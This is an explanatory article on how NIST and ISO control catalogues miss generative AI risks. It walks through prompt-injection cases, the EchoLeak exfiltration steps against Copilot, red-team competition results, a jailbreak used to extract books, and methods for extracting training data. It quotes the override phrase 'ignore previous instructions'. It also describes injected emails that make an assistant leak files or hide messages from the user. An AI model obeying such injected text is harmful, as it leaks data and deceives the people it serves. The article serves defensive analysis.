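# Generative AI risks that security control catalogues miss, and how the catalogues can be extended

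## What is a security control catalogue, and what do data protection controls assume?

A security control catalogue is a published, numbered list of safeguards. Organisations choose the safeguards they need to protect their information systems, and assessors use the same text to check that those safeguards are in place. A widely used example is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2005.

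The catalogues grew up around systems that store records and pass them between known users. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code in response to a request, fits them less well. Four risks stand out:

- Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions.
- Attackers can recover training data from a finished model.
- In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending in updates while keeping their data. The updates can leak that data, and a participant can sabotage the model.
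- An AI system that acts through software tools can do so without anyone monitoring what it does.

### Controls and catalogues

A control is a stated technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation implements and an assessor can check. Encrypting a database is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve the deletion of a backup. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the fifth revision of SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls grouped into 20 families. Each family has a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control and SI for System and Information Integrity. The controls are mandatory for US federal information systems and voluntary for everyone else.

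NIST revises the catalogue from time to time, but has been slow to revise it for AI. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, noted in April 2025 that NIST had not yet issued a revised catalogue for AI systems. NIST's next release, in August, covered software development, updates and integrity, and left the preselected sets of controls unchanged.

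Many companies work instead from ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security that organisations can be certified against. Its companion, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on implementing the controls listed in an annex to ISO/IEC 27001. The CIS Controls, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are a much shorter, prioritised list of defensive measures.

### The anatomy of a control

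NIST illustrates the structure of a control with AU-4, Audit Storage Capacity. The one-sentence base control requires the organisation to allocate enough storage for its audit records to meet a retention requirement, which is left blank. The organisation fills in this blank, called an organisation-defined parameter, and the chosen value becomes part of the control. One company might choose ninety days and another seven years.

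The next part is a discussion of how a system with too little storage may lose some of its auditing capability, followed by a list of related controls. AU-4 has one control enhancement, AU-4(1), under which the organisation moves audit records to a different system at a frequency that it sets. An enhancement adds to or strengthens its base control, so an organisation cannot select AU-4(1) without AU-4. The last part is a list of references, which is empty for AU-4.

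Some controls include a list of options as well as a blank to fill in. Under SC-28, which covers information at rest, the organisation chooses whether to protect confidentiality, integrity or both, and then names the information concerned. Assessors test the implementation against the completed statement, so two companies can satisfy SC-28 while protecting different things. If a company does not name its AI models among the information at rest, an assessor has little reason to look at them.

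### From catalogue to working system

Suppose a company wants to give its staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads an employee's mail, searches the company's internal files and sends messages on the employee's behalf. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the company would first prepare by assigning roles and setting out how much risk it tolerates. It would then work through six further steps:

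1. Categorise the system. The company rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings sets the impact level of the whole system. If leaked mail would do moderate harm and the other two ratings are low, the assistant is a moderate-impact system.
2. Select controls. The company starts from a baseline, a preselected set of controls for systems of a given impact level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains one each for low, moderate and high impact, and a separate privacy baseline for systems that handle personal information. The company then tailors the baseline: it fills in the parameters, removes controls that do not apply, substitutes equivalents where it needs to and adds controls for risks that the baseline leaves out. It cannot drop a control arbitrarily. It has to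 record a reason, and the responsible officials have to approve it.
3. Implement the controls and document how they work in this system.
4. Assess them. NIST asks whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results.
5. Authorise the system. A senior official decides, on the evidence of the assessment, whether it may run.
6. Monitor the controls and the risks for as long as the system operates.

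The official who authorises the assistant also accepts its residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Kressel and colleagues point out that an organisation can also transfer this risk or manage it by other means, such as insurance or contingency planning. The organisation has to know what the risk is to do any of these. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors whose criteria come from conventional systems may fail to address threats specific to AI, in which case the official accepts a risk that nobody has described.

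### The usual data protection controls

A data protection control limits who can collect, read, keep, move or disclose data. The table lists the common ones, where each appears in NIST's catalogue, and the threat it addresses.

| Control | SP 800-53 | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | SC-28(1) | An intruder copies or alters a disk, file or database |
| Encryption in transit | SC-8 | Someone intercepts or changes data on its way across a network |
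| Access rights | AC-3, AC-6 | A person or process reaches data that its task does not require |
| Minimisation | SI-12(1) | The organisation processes personal details it has no need for, and so puts them at risk |
| De-identification | SI-19 | Someone with access to a dataset connects a record to a person |
| Retention limits | SI-12(3), SI-21 | An attacker finds old data that the organisation no longer needed |
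| Data loss prevention | SC-7(10) | Data leaves the organisation's systems, through malice or by mistake |

NIST does not present these controls as complete protection. It treats re-identification as a residual risk of de-identified data and offers an enhancement, SI-19(8), in which a tester with a specified budget, skills and inside knowledge tries to identify people in the dataset. NIST cautions that even this test alone cannot prove that the de-identification is sufficient. SC-7(10) also requires the organisation to run exfiltration tests at an interval it chooses. The text of most controls includes no such adversarial test. This hardly matters for AU-4, since an assessor can measure disk space, but it matters more for safeguards that an attacker is trying to get around.

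### How the assistant works

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers that store what it has learned (not the blanks in a control, which are also called parameters). The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. The company assistant's context window might hold the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, two emails and a page from a contract, in one continuous sequence.

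Retrieval is a search step that finds relevant documents and copies passages from them into the context window. A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, query a system or change something outside itself. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, so the company assistant is an agent.

**Example – Replying to a supplier**

An employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about a delivery date. The model makes a tool call to the mail system, and the supplier's email enters the context window. It then searches the file store, retrieves the delivery clause of the contract, drafts a reply and makes another tool call to send it. The model chose each next step after reading the results of earlier ones, including the supplier's email, instead of following a sequence that a programmer had written in advance.

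*Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) maps attacks to system components and singles out retrieval and tool integration as places where the attack surface expands.

### Four assumptions

NIST publishes the assumptions behind its baselines, including that information in the systems is relatively persistent, that the systems have multiple users and that they run in networked environments. It also lists conditions that the baselines don't cover, such as insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay in a system for a long time). An organisation that faces those conditions will probably need additional controls.

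The four assumptions below are inferred from the wording of individual controls; NIST does not list them. Each holds reasonably well for a mail server or a payroll database.

**Data protection controls assume that data sits in places an organisation can list and delete from.** NIST's CM-12 requires the organisation to document where specified information resides, which components process it and who has access. SI-12(3) extends disposal to copies, archives and system logs. These controls work for a mailbox, but if the company trains a model on the mail, traces of it may end up in the parameters, where there is no row or file to erase. According to Kressel and colleagues, a locally run model that stays the same while it handles sensitive information leaks nothing later as a direct result. If the model does change, they say, the organisation must assume that the information is now part of it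 and treat the model itself as sensitive. The controls' assumption fails when training data can be recovered from a model, because a record can come back out after the organisation has deleted every listed copy.

**Instructions are separate from data.** Under SI-10(6), organisations should prevent untrusted data injections, and NIST suggests parameterised interfaces as one method. These send a command to a database separately from the values it works on, so nothing a customer types into a form can alter the command. A language model receives both instructions and content as text in the same context window. Prompt injection therefore breaks this assumption. For example, an email that the assistant opens to summarise can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

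**The controls assume that every action comes from an identified user or a fixed program.** Under IA-2, the organisation identifies each user and links that identity to the processes acting for them. When a clerk runs a payroll program, a log entry in the clerk's name is informative because the program does only what its code prescribes. The company assistant also works under an employee's identity, but it chooses its actions at run time, partly in response to text written by strangers. Unmonitored tool use breaks this assumption because the log can show a valid identity for an action that the employee neither requested nor saw.

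**Authorised access is safe access.** Only part of the catalogue makes this assumption. NIST states that under discretionary access control (AC-3(4)), users with access to information face no constraint on what they do with it, including passing it on. Mandatory access control (AC-3(3)) restricts onward sharing, and information flow enforcement (AC-4) regulates where data may travel regardless of who may read it, but NIST notes that commercial off-the-shelf products generally lack the more advanced forms of flow enforcement. In federated learning, authorised access can be unsafe for both the server and the participants. The server is authorised to collect participants' updates but may be able to reconstruct private data from them, and a properly enrolled participant can send an update that damages the model.

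A risk can involve more than one assumption. For example, a prompt injection that makes the assistant forward a confidential file breaks the second assumption, but it causes harm through the fourth, because the assistant had permission to open the file and send mail.

### Four kinds of gap

A catalogue can fail to address an AI risk in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

- The control is missing: no safeguard in the catalogue addresses the risk. A catalogue with nothing on corrupted updates from federated learning participants has a gap of this kind, and somebody has to write a new control.
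- The control is untailored: it exists, but its text does not explain how to apply it to AI. Least privilege, AC-6, limits users and processes to the access that their tasks require. It plainly covers the company assistant, but it gives no guidance on what an agent's task requires when the agent decides its own steps. Here the remedy may be an overlay, a set of additions and adjustments that fits a catalogue's controls to one kind of system.
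- The control is ineffective: it applies, the organisation has implemented it correctly, and the attack succeeds anyway. If an injected instruction makes the assistant mail a contract to an attacker, encryption in transit protects the contract all the way to the attacker's inbox.
- The matter is out of scope: the framework never meant to cover it. Kressel and colleagues, for instance, leave fairness and explainability out of *SAFE-AI* because they do not regard them as directly related to security. An organisation that cares about them needs a different framework.

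Ineffective controls may be common. *Securing Generative AI Systems* classes many generative AI risks as "structural rather than configurable", which means that better settings on existing defences will not remove them. Ineffective controls are also easy to overlook on paper. Organisations often look for gaps with a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's controls to another's, or to a list of threats. NIST publishes a crosswalk between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, and warns users not to assume that matched controls are equivalent. A missing control shows up in such a table as an empty row, but an ineffective control still fills its row, so somebody has to run the attack with the control switched on to find it.

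## Why do input checks and access rules not stop prompt injection?

Input checks reject content that breaks a rule, and access rules block users who lack permission. A prompt injection gets past input checks because it is ordinary text, and past access rules because the assistant that acts on it has permission.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens (short pieces, such as a word or part of a word) and replaces each with a number. The company assistant's whole context window, emails included, becomes one sequence of these numbers. The model then calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the tokens so far:

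p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The assistant writes its replies this way, and also its tool calls, which are text in a format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out.

The formula has no term for who wrote a token. Developers insert markers to show where the standing instructions end and a tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to obey text that follows the developer's marker than text that follows a tool's, but no separate mechanism prevents the model from acting on an instruction in an email.

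In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the assistant. In an indirect one, the attacker puts it in an email, web page or document that the assistant later reads for someone else. Access rules can stop strangers from logging in to a company's assistant, but anyone who knows an employee's address can send that employee an email that the assistant may read.

### The comparison with SQL injection

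Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a program pastes the surname from a web form into the text of a query. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the surname early, then add more SQL, which the database runs as a command.

Parameterised queries, which NIST suggests under SI-10(6), solve this. The database works out the structure of the command with a placeholder for the surname, so it can then only treat the surname as a value to look up.

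The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. It argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because the comparison suggests that a similar cure exists. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a defence can enforce that difference. A language model only ever predicts the next token, so it gives a defence no such difference to enforce. The paper concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

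This is a judgement about current models, not a proof, but it is hard to say what the equivalent of a placeholder would be. A placeholder lets a database handle a surname as data without interpreting its meaning. But an employee who asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question wants the supplier's email to affect what the assistant does, including which contract clause it looks up. Whether a sentence in the email is a question to answer or an instruction to ignore depends on its meaning and on what the employee intended.

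David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy instead, an older term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, an organisation should reduce the likelihood and impact of an injection and expect some risk to remain. If it cannot tolerate that risk, it should probably not use a language model for the task.

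### A hostile email meets the controls

**Example – A request from a stranger**

An outsider sends an employee a message that looks like a routine note about a delivery, but one paragraph asks the reader to send back the current supplier contract. The next morning, without opening the message, the employee asks an AI assistant to deal with the overnight mail. The assistant reads the message, finds the contract and sends it to the outsider.

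The company rated this assistant as a moderate-impact system. According to Kressel and colleagues, NIST's moderate baseline includes input validation, least privilege and information flow enforcement, so the company would have started with all three. The controls would meet the email in roughly this order:

1. **Encryption in transit (SC-8)** works as intended. Nobody intercepts or alters the message on its way, so the attacker's words arrive intact.

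2. **Authentication (IA-2)** also works. The employee has logged in properly, and the attacker never tries to, so there is no login to refuse.

3. **Input validation (SI-10)** has little to check. In NIST's discussion of the control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* reproduces, the danger comes from applications that build structured messages out of unencoded input, such as a query with special characters in it. NIST's remedy is to screen inputs before they reach an interpreter. This suits a date field, where a program can reject anything that is not a date. The body of an email can contain any text at all, and a polite request for a contract has no special characters to encode.

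4. **Least privilege (AC-6)** limits the damage without preventing the attack. An assistant with no access to the personnel files cannot leak them. This one needs the contracts and the mail system for its normal work, however, and the attack uses nothing else.

5. **Output filtering (SI-15)** requires the organisation to check that a program's output is "consistent with the expected content", in the wording that Open Security Architecture gives. NIST's example is again SQL injection, where a page that normally shows one record might suddenly show thousands. The expected output of a mail assistant is an email, sometimes with an attachment, and the stolen contract fits that description.

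6. **Information flow enforcement (AC-4)** could have stopped the theft. The company would have to label the contract as internal and block the assistant from sending labelled files to any address outside an approved list. Such a rule does not depend on recognising the injection. But it also blocks replies to genuine suppliers until somebody adds them to the list, and it does nothing about passages that the assistant copies out of the contract into the body of a message, unless the label follows the text.

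### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

The attacker needed to send only one email containing instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with the employee's own documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server. The employee's browser requested that address automatically, without a click, which sent the information to the attacker. Restricting Copilot to people inside the organisation gave no protection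 because the attacker never had to use it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack to controls in SP 800-53. The paper is based on public accounts, and Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack.

| Step | What should have stopped it | What went wrong | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier trained to detect injections | The instructions read like a request to a human recipient | SI-10, SI-8, SI-4 |
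| Copilot retrieves it for an answer | Separation of outside and internal content | Both entered the same context | AC-6 |
| The answer contains an outside link | A filter that removes such links | The filter recognised one way of writing a link and missed another | AC-4, SC-7, SI-4 |
| The browser loads an image from the link | A list of domains that the browser may contact | A Microsoft service on the list fetched the attacker's address | AC-4, SC-7, SI-4 |
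| The answer hides its origin | Copilot's references to its sources | The email asked the reader not to mention it | AU-3, AU-6, AU-12 |

The catalogue had a control for every step of the attack. Least privilege (AC-6) was untailored because it includes no guidance to keep a stranger's email and a confidential file out of the same context window. Input validation was ineffective: Microsoft had a filter built for this kind of attack, but the attacker got past it with careful phrasing. The link filter and the domain list both had flaws that engineers know how to fix, and fixing them would have stopped the theft even if Copilot had still followed the email's instructions.

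Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. To Ravia's knowledge, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Aim has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such attacks, but the filters that failed belonged to Microsoft, and customers could not have repaired them.

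Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind, but Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Official vulnerability records still use older terms. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and classes it as command injection. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) puts another Copilot flaw in the same class, which it defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements used in a command". The definition fits a stray quotation mark in SQL, but an instruction in plain English has no such element, so a developer who took the label literally would look for the wrong fix.

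### How SAFE-AI classifies prompt attacks

MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, which matches threats to existing SP 800-53 controls, covers prompt attacks in several places. One is an entry on insecure deserialization. In conventional software, this happens when a program rebuilds objects from stored or transmitted data without checking them, and so may run an attacker's code. *SAFE-AI* calls prompt attacks on language models the most prominent recent examples. It assigns SI-10 to the platform, the model and the data, and SC-5 (denial-of-service protection) to the platform.

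*SAFE-AI* also has separate entries for direct and indirect prompt injection. For direct injection, it lists access enforcement (AC-3), malicious code protection (SI-3), system monitoring (SI-4) and SI-10. For indirect injection, it omits AC-3, which makes sense when the attacker never logs in, and adds least privilege, audit review (AU-6) and access restrictions for change (CM-5). Only SI-10 appears in all three entries.

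Kressel and colleagues do not present this as a solution. They concede in the deserialization entry that attackers may exploit unknown flaws in a model's logic even through carefully sanitised and validated input. They add under indirect injection that a prompt can come from any data source the organisation does not control and need not look malicious. An assessor could therefore find every listed control in place in a system that still follows instructions in hostile emails.

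The lists also leave out most of the controls that would have contained EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral placed the data leak under AC-4 and SC-7 (boundary protection). *SAFE-AI* lists neither control under prompt injection, though it includes both elsewhere and assigns AC-4 to an entry on sensitive information disclosure that mentions crafted prompts. It does not select SI-15 at all. An assessor who worked only from the injection entries would mostly check what enters the system and who may use it, and might never check where the output can go.

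### Filters and labels

The most obvious defence is to catch hostile text before the model reads it. Simple filters block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises caution with these filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A separate model trained to recognise injections, called a classifier, handles new wording better, but Ravia reports a shortage of good examples of real injections for training.

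Such defences can also fail once attackers adapt to them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that attackers who did so have easily bypassed mechanisms with earlier reported attack success rates of zero.

Developers can also label the untrusted text by putting each email between tags and telling the model not to treat anything inside them as instructions. The model can ignore the tags because they are also tokens, but David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder.

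In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a combination of these measures. Their test chatbot, built on the small open model Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company and read customer emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts against it three times each. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then stripped the markup from retrieved documents, wrapped each email in tags and tested again. The overall attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

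That figure mixes prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules. For indirect injection through retrieved documents, the rate fell from 75% to 10%. This category had only ten prompts, or 30 runs, and the published rates are presumably rounded, since 75% of 30 is not a whole number.

The study suggests that two low-effort changes can stop many unsophisticated attacks on a weakly protected chatbot. It is poor evidence of how well they would work against a determined attacker, because Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not report letting anyone rewrite the prompts to get around the new defences. They also do not report whether the chatbot still answered ordinary questions as well as before. They rate the remaining risk as medium and say that no current mitigation removes it.

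### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the model to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over anything in a tool result, an ordering OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a further step, an automated attacker that OpenAI developed through self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. GPT-5.6 resisted injections better than OpenAI's earlier models in every evaluation, including one that replayed attacks by human competitors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attack comes directly through chat, but fails more often when it comes through tools and outside content, as most attacks on the company assistant do.

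The human attacks came from a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a specified harmful action and not reveal it in its final answer to the user. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

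Participants could see the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. They also found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

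A low rate per attempt is less comforting when the attacker can send as many emails as they like. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because if one version of an attack fails, similar versions will often fail too, so this calculation overstates the risk.

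In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The same model can thus be nearly safe in one product and unsafe in another, so a single robustness score for a model is hard to use.

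Later models in 2026 did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser software, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a general test from the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that resistance to prompt injection showed the largest gains over Opus 4.8 among its safety tests for agents.

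This is real progress, and for some uses the remaining risk may be small enough to accept. But a parameterised query gives a different kind of assurance, because it works for every possible input. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, however, and a company that builds its own assistant on the same model would have to test that assistant separately.

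Newer models do not always improve on every measure either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, although The Decoder places Mythos 5 second on the Gray Swan test, at 2.6%. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection had improved by September. An organisation whose supplier updates the model automatically could gain or lose protection without changing any of its controls.

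In December 2025, OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The company had just given its browser agent a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, after its own testers found a new class of attack.

### Designs that limit the damage

The remaining defences restrict what can happen when the model obeys the attacker. David C recommends putting most of the effort into defences of this kind that ordinary software enforces without relying on the model's judgement.

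David C quotes a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the company assistant would have only a stranger's rights after opening a stranger's email, so it could not fetch the contract. It also could not answer the genuine supplier's question about a delivery date, because the supplier has no access to the company's files either. The employee would have to look up the clause or approve the step.

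CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is meant to preserve more of the system's usefulness. One model receives the employee's request but not the email, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, processes the email and extracts the values the plan needs, such as an order number. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call.

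Like a parameterised query, this design fixes the structure of the task before the untrusted text arrives. The separation is in the software around the models, and the model that reads the email is as easy to manipulate as before. A hostile email could still make it return the wrong order number, but could not add a step that sends the contract to somebody else. The design also makes the assistant less flexible. If an employee asks it to do whatever the supplier's email requests, nobody can write the plan without reading the email. A second 2025 paper, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several architectures for different situations, and an organisation would have to choose one for each kind of task.

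A simpler rule comes from what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. Any system that combines them is open to theft of the kind seen in EchoLeak. The company assistant has all three, and removing any one would break the chain. It could:

- work without the internal files
- ignore mail from outside the company
- write drafts that only the employee can send.

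The last of these probably causes the least disruption, since the employee can check the recipient and the attachment before anything leaves. But data can also leave without anyone sending a message. Copilot could not send email on its own, and in EchoLeak the data left through an image that the browser loaded. Reddy and Gujral expect strict limits on which addresses the browser may contact to stop such a leak, but they expect labels on outside content to fail if used alone. They did not test either prediction.

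Blocking every route by which data could leave the company would still not stop attacks that do their harm inside it. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The injected text makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the system, and the assistant uses only a permission it needs for sorting mail.

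## What can be recovered from a trained model, and which privacy controls limit it?

An attacker who can query a language model can sometimes recover passages from its training data, or find out whether a particular record was in it. Encryption, access rights and deletion do little to prevent this, because the attacker may be an authorised user and the data is now in the model's parameters. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. It can guarantee a limit on how well some of these attacks work, but it makes models less accurate. Other measures reduce accuracy less but don't provide a guarantee.

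Prompt injection lets attackers steal documents that an assistant can open. The attacks in this section instead recover what a model learned in training. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant (trains the existing model further) on several years of staff email.

### Five kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker gets | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Passages that the model memorised | Permission to send prompts, and often a guess at how the passage begins |
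| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | The record, and some measure of how well the model predicts it |
| Model inversion | Features of the training data or of a private input | In the classic form, the model's confidence scores for many trial inputs |
| Embedding inversion | The text behind a stored embedding | A copy of the embedding, and usually access to the model that produced it |
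| Model theft | A copy or an imitation of the model | The file of parameters, or a large number of the model's answers |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, which software uses to find related passages. The company assistant's retrieval step may rely on a database of embeddings. Nobody can read an embedding by eye, so a company may protect that database less carefully than the documents it was made from. An older guide from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security advice, recommends treating the whole retrieval store, embeddings included, like training data.

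Membership inference matters only when membership itself reveals something. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* gives the example of a model that predicts criminal careers from the histories of known criminals. Anyone who learns that a person was in that training set learns that they are a convicted or alleged criminal.

Model theft can make the other attacks easier. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, inversion and membership inference are much more efficient with full access to the model. A stolen parameter file is detailed enough for these attacks, while an imitation trained on the model's answers usually isn't. The usual controls do help here, because the company can encrypt the parameter file and restrict access to it like any other file.

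### Memorisation

If a passage appears often enough in training, a model can learn to predict all of it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as the model assigning an unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that its parameters encode information about that sequence. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the sequence.

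The probability that a model produces a passage y of ℓ tokens after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yℓ | p, y₁, …, yℓ₋₁)

Small differences in per-token probability compound over a long passage. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so about once in 200 attempts.

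A model can also produce a training passage because the passage is easy to guess. To distinguish guessing from memorization, Cooper and colleagues compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as encyclopedia entries written after its training ended. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the training passages, and for the unseen passages at about 24% of that rate. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

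Anyone who tests a company's model for leaks needs to make the same comparison, with at least 99 unseen passages to claim memorisation at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test cannot rule out memorisation when a passage does not stand out, because the model may still encode it in a way that this prompt did not bring out.

Conversely, a model can memorise a passage that nobody could extract by asking repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), some 50-token book passages stood out from the unseen text even though the probability of generating them was as low as 10⁻²⁷.

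### Books recovered from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker can do with a customer's access, without seeing the model's parameters. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from four commercial models. They gave each model a snippet from the start of a book, asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known technique to get past their safeguards.

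They measured the share of each book that came back nearly word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words. The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of four books, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The books were not a typical sample either, since the researchers mainly chose ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. Even so, the results show that a model's refusal to recite a book is poor evidence that the model doesn't contain it.

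Open-weight models give an attacker more control. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models. Memorisation varied widely between books and was greatest in the larger models. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

Fine-tuning a model can make it reproduce text it memorised in earlier training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on an ordinary writing task made commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of the text of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. That measure counts matches as short as five words, so it probably overstates the problem, although some matches ran to hundreds of words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats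 the effect as well established, and describes recovering pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through the public service. A company should therefore grant permission to fine-tune a model separately from permission to use it, and treat fine-tuning as the riskier of the two.

None of these experiments tested private email. A famous book appears on the internet many times, in whole or in part, while most emails exist in only a few copies. But a company that fine-tunes a model on a small archive may train on it several times, and each pass makes memorisation more likely.

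### Membership inference at scale

The strongest membership inference attacks compare the target model with reference models. The attacker trains many models on random selections of similar data, some with the record in question and some without, and measures how each group scores that record. The attacker then checks which group the target model's score resembles. Training that many large models usually takes too much compute, so earlier studies used weaker attacks or very small datasets.

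In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on web text and used 128 reference models for each main attack. They report success as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than one from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

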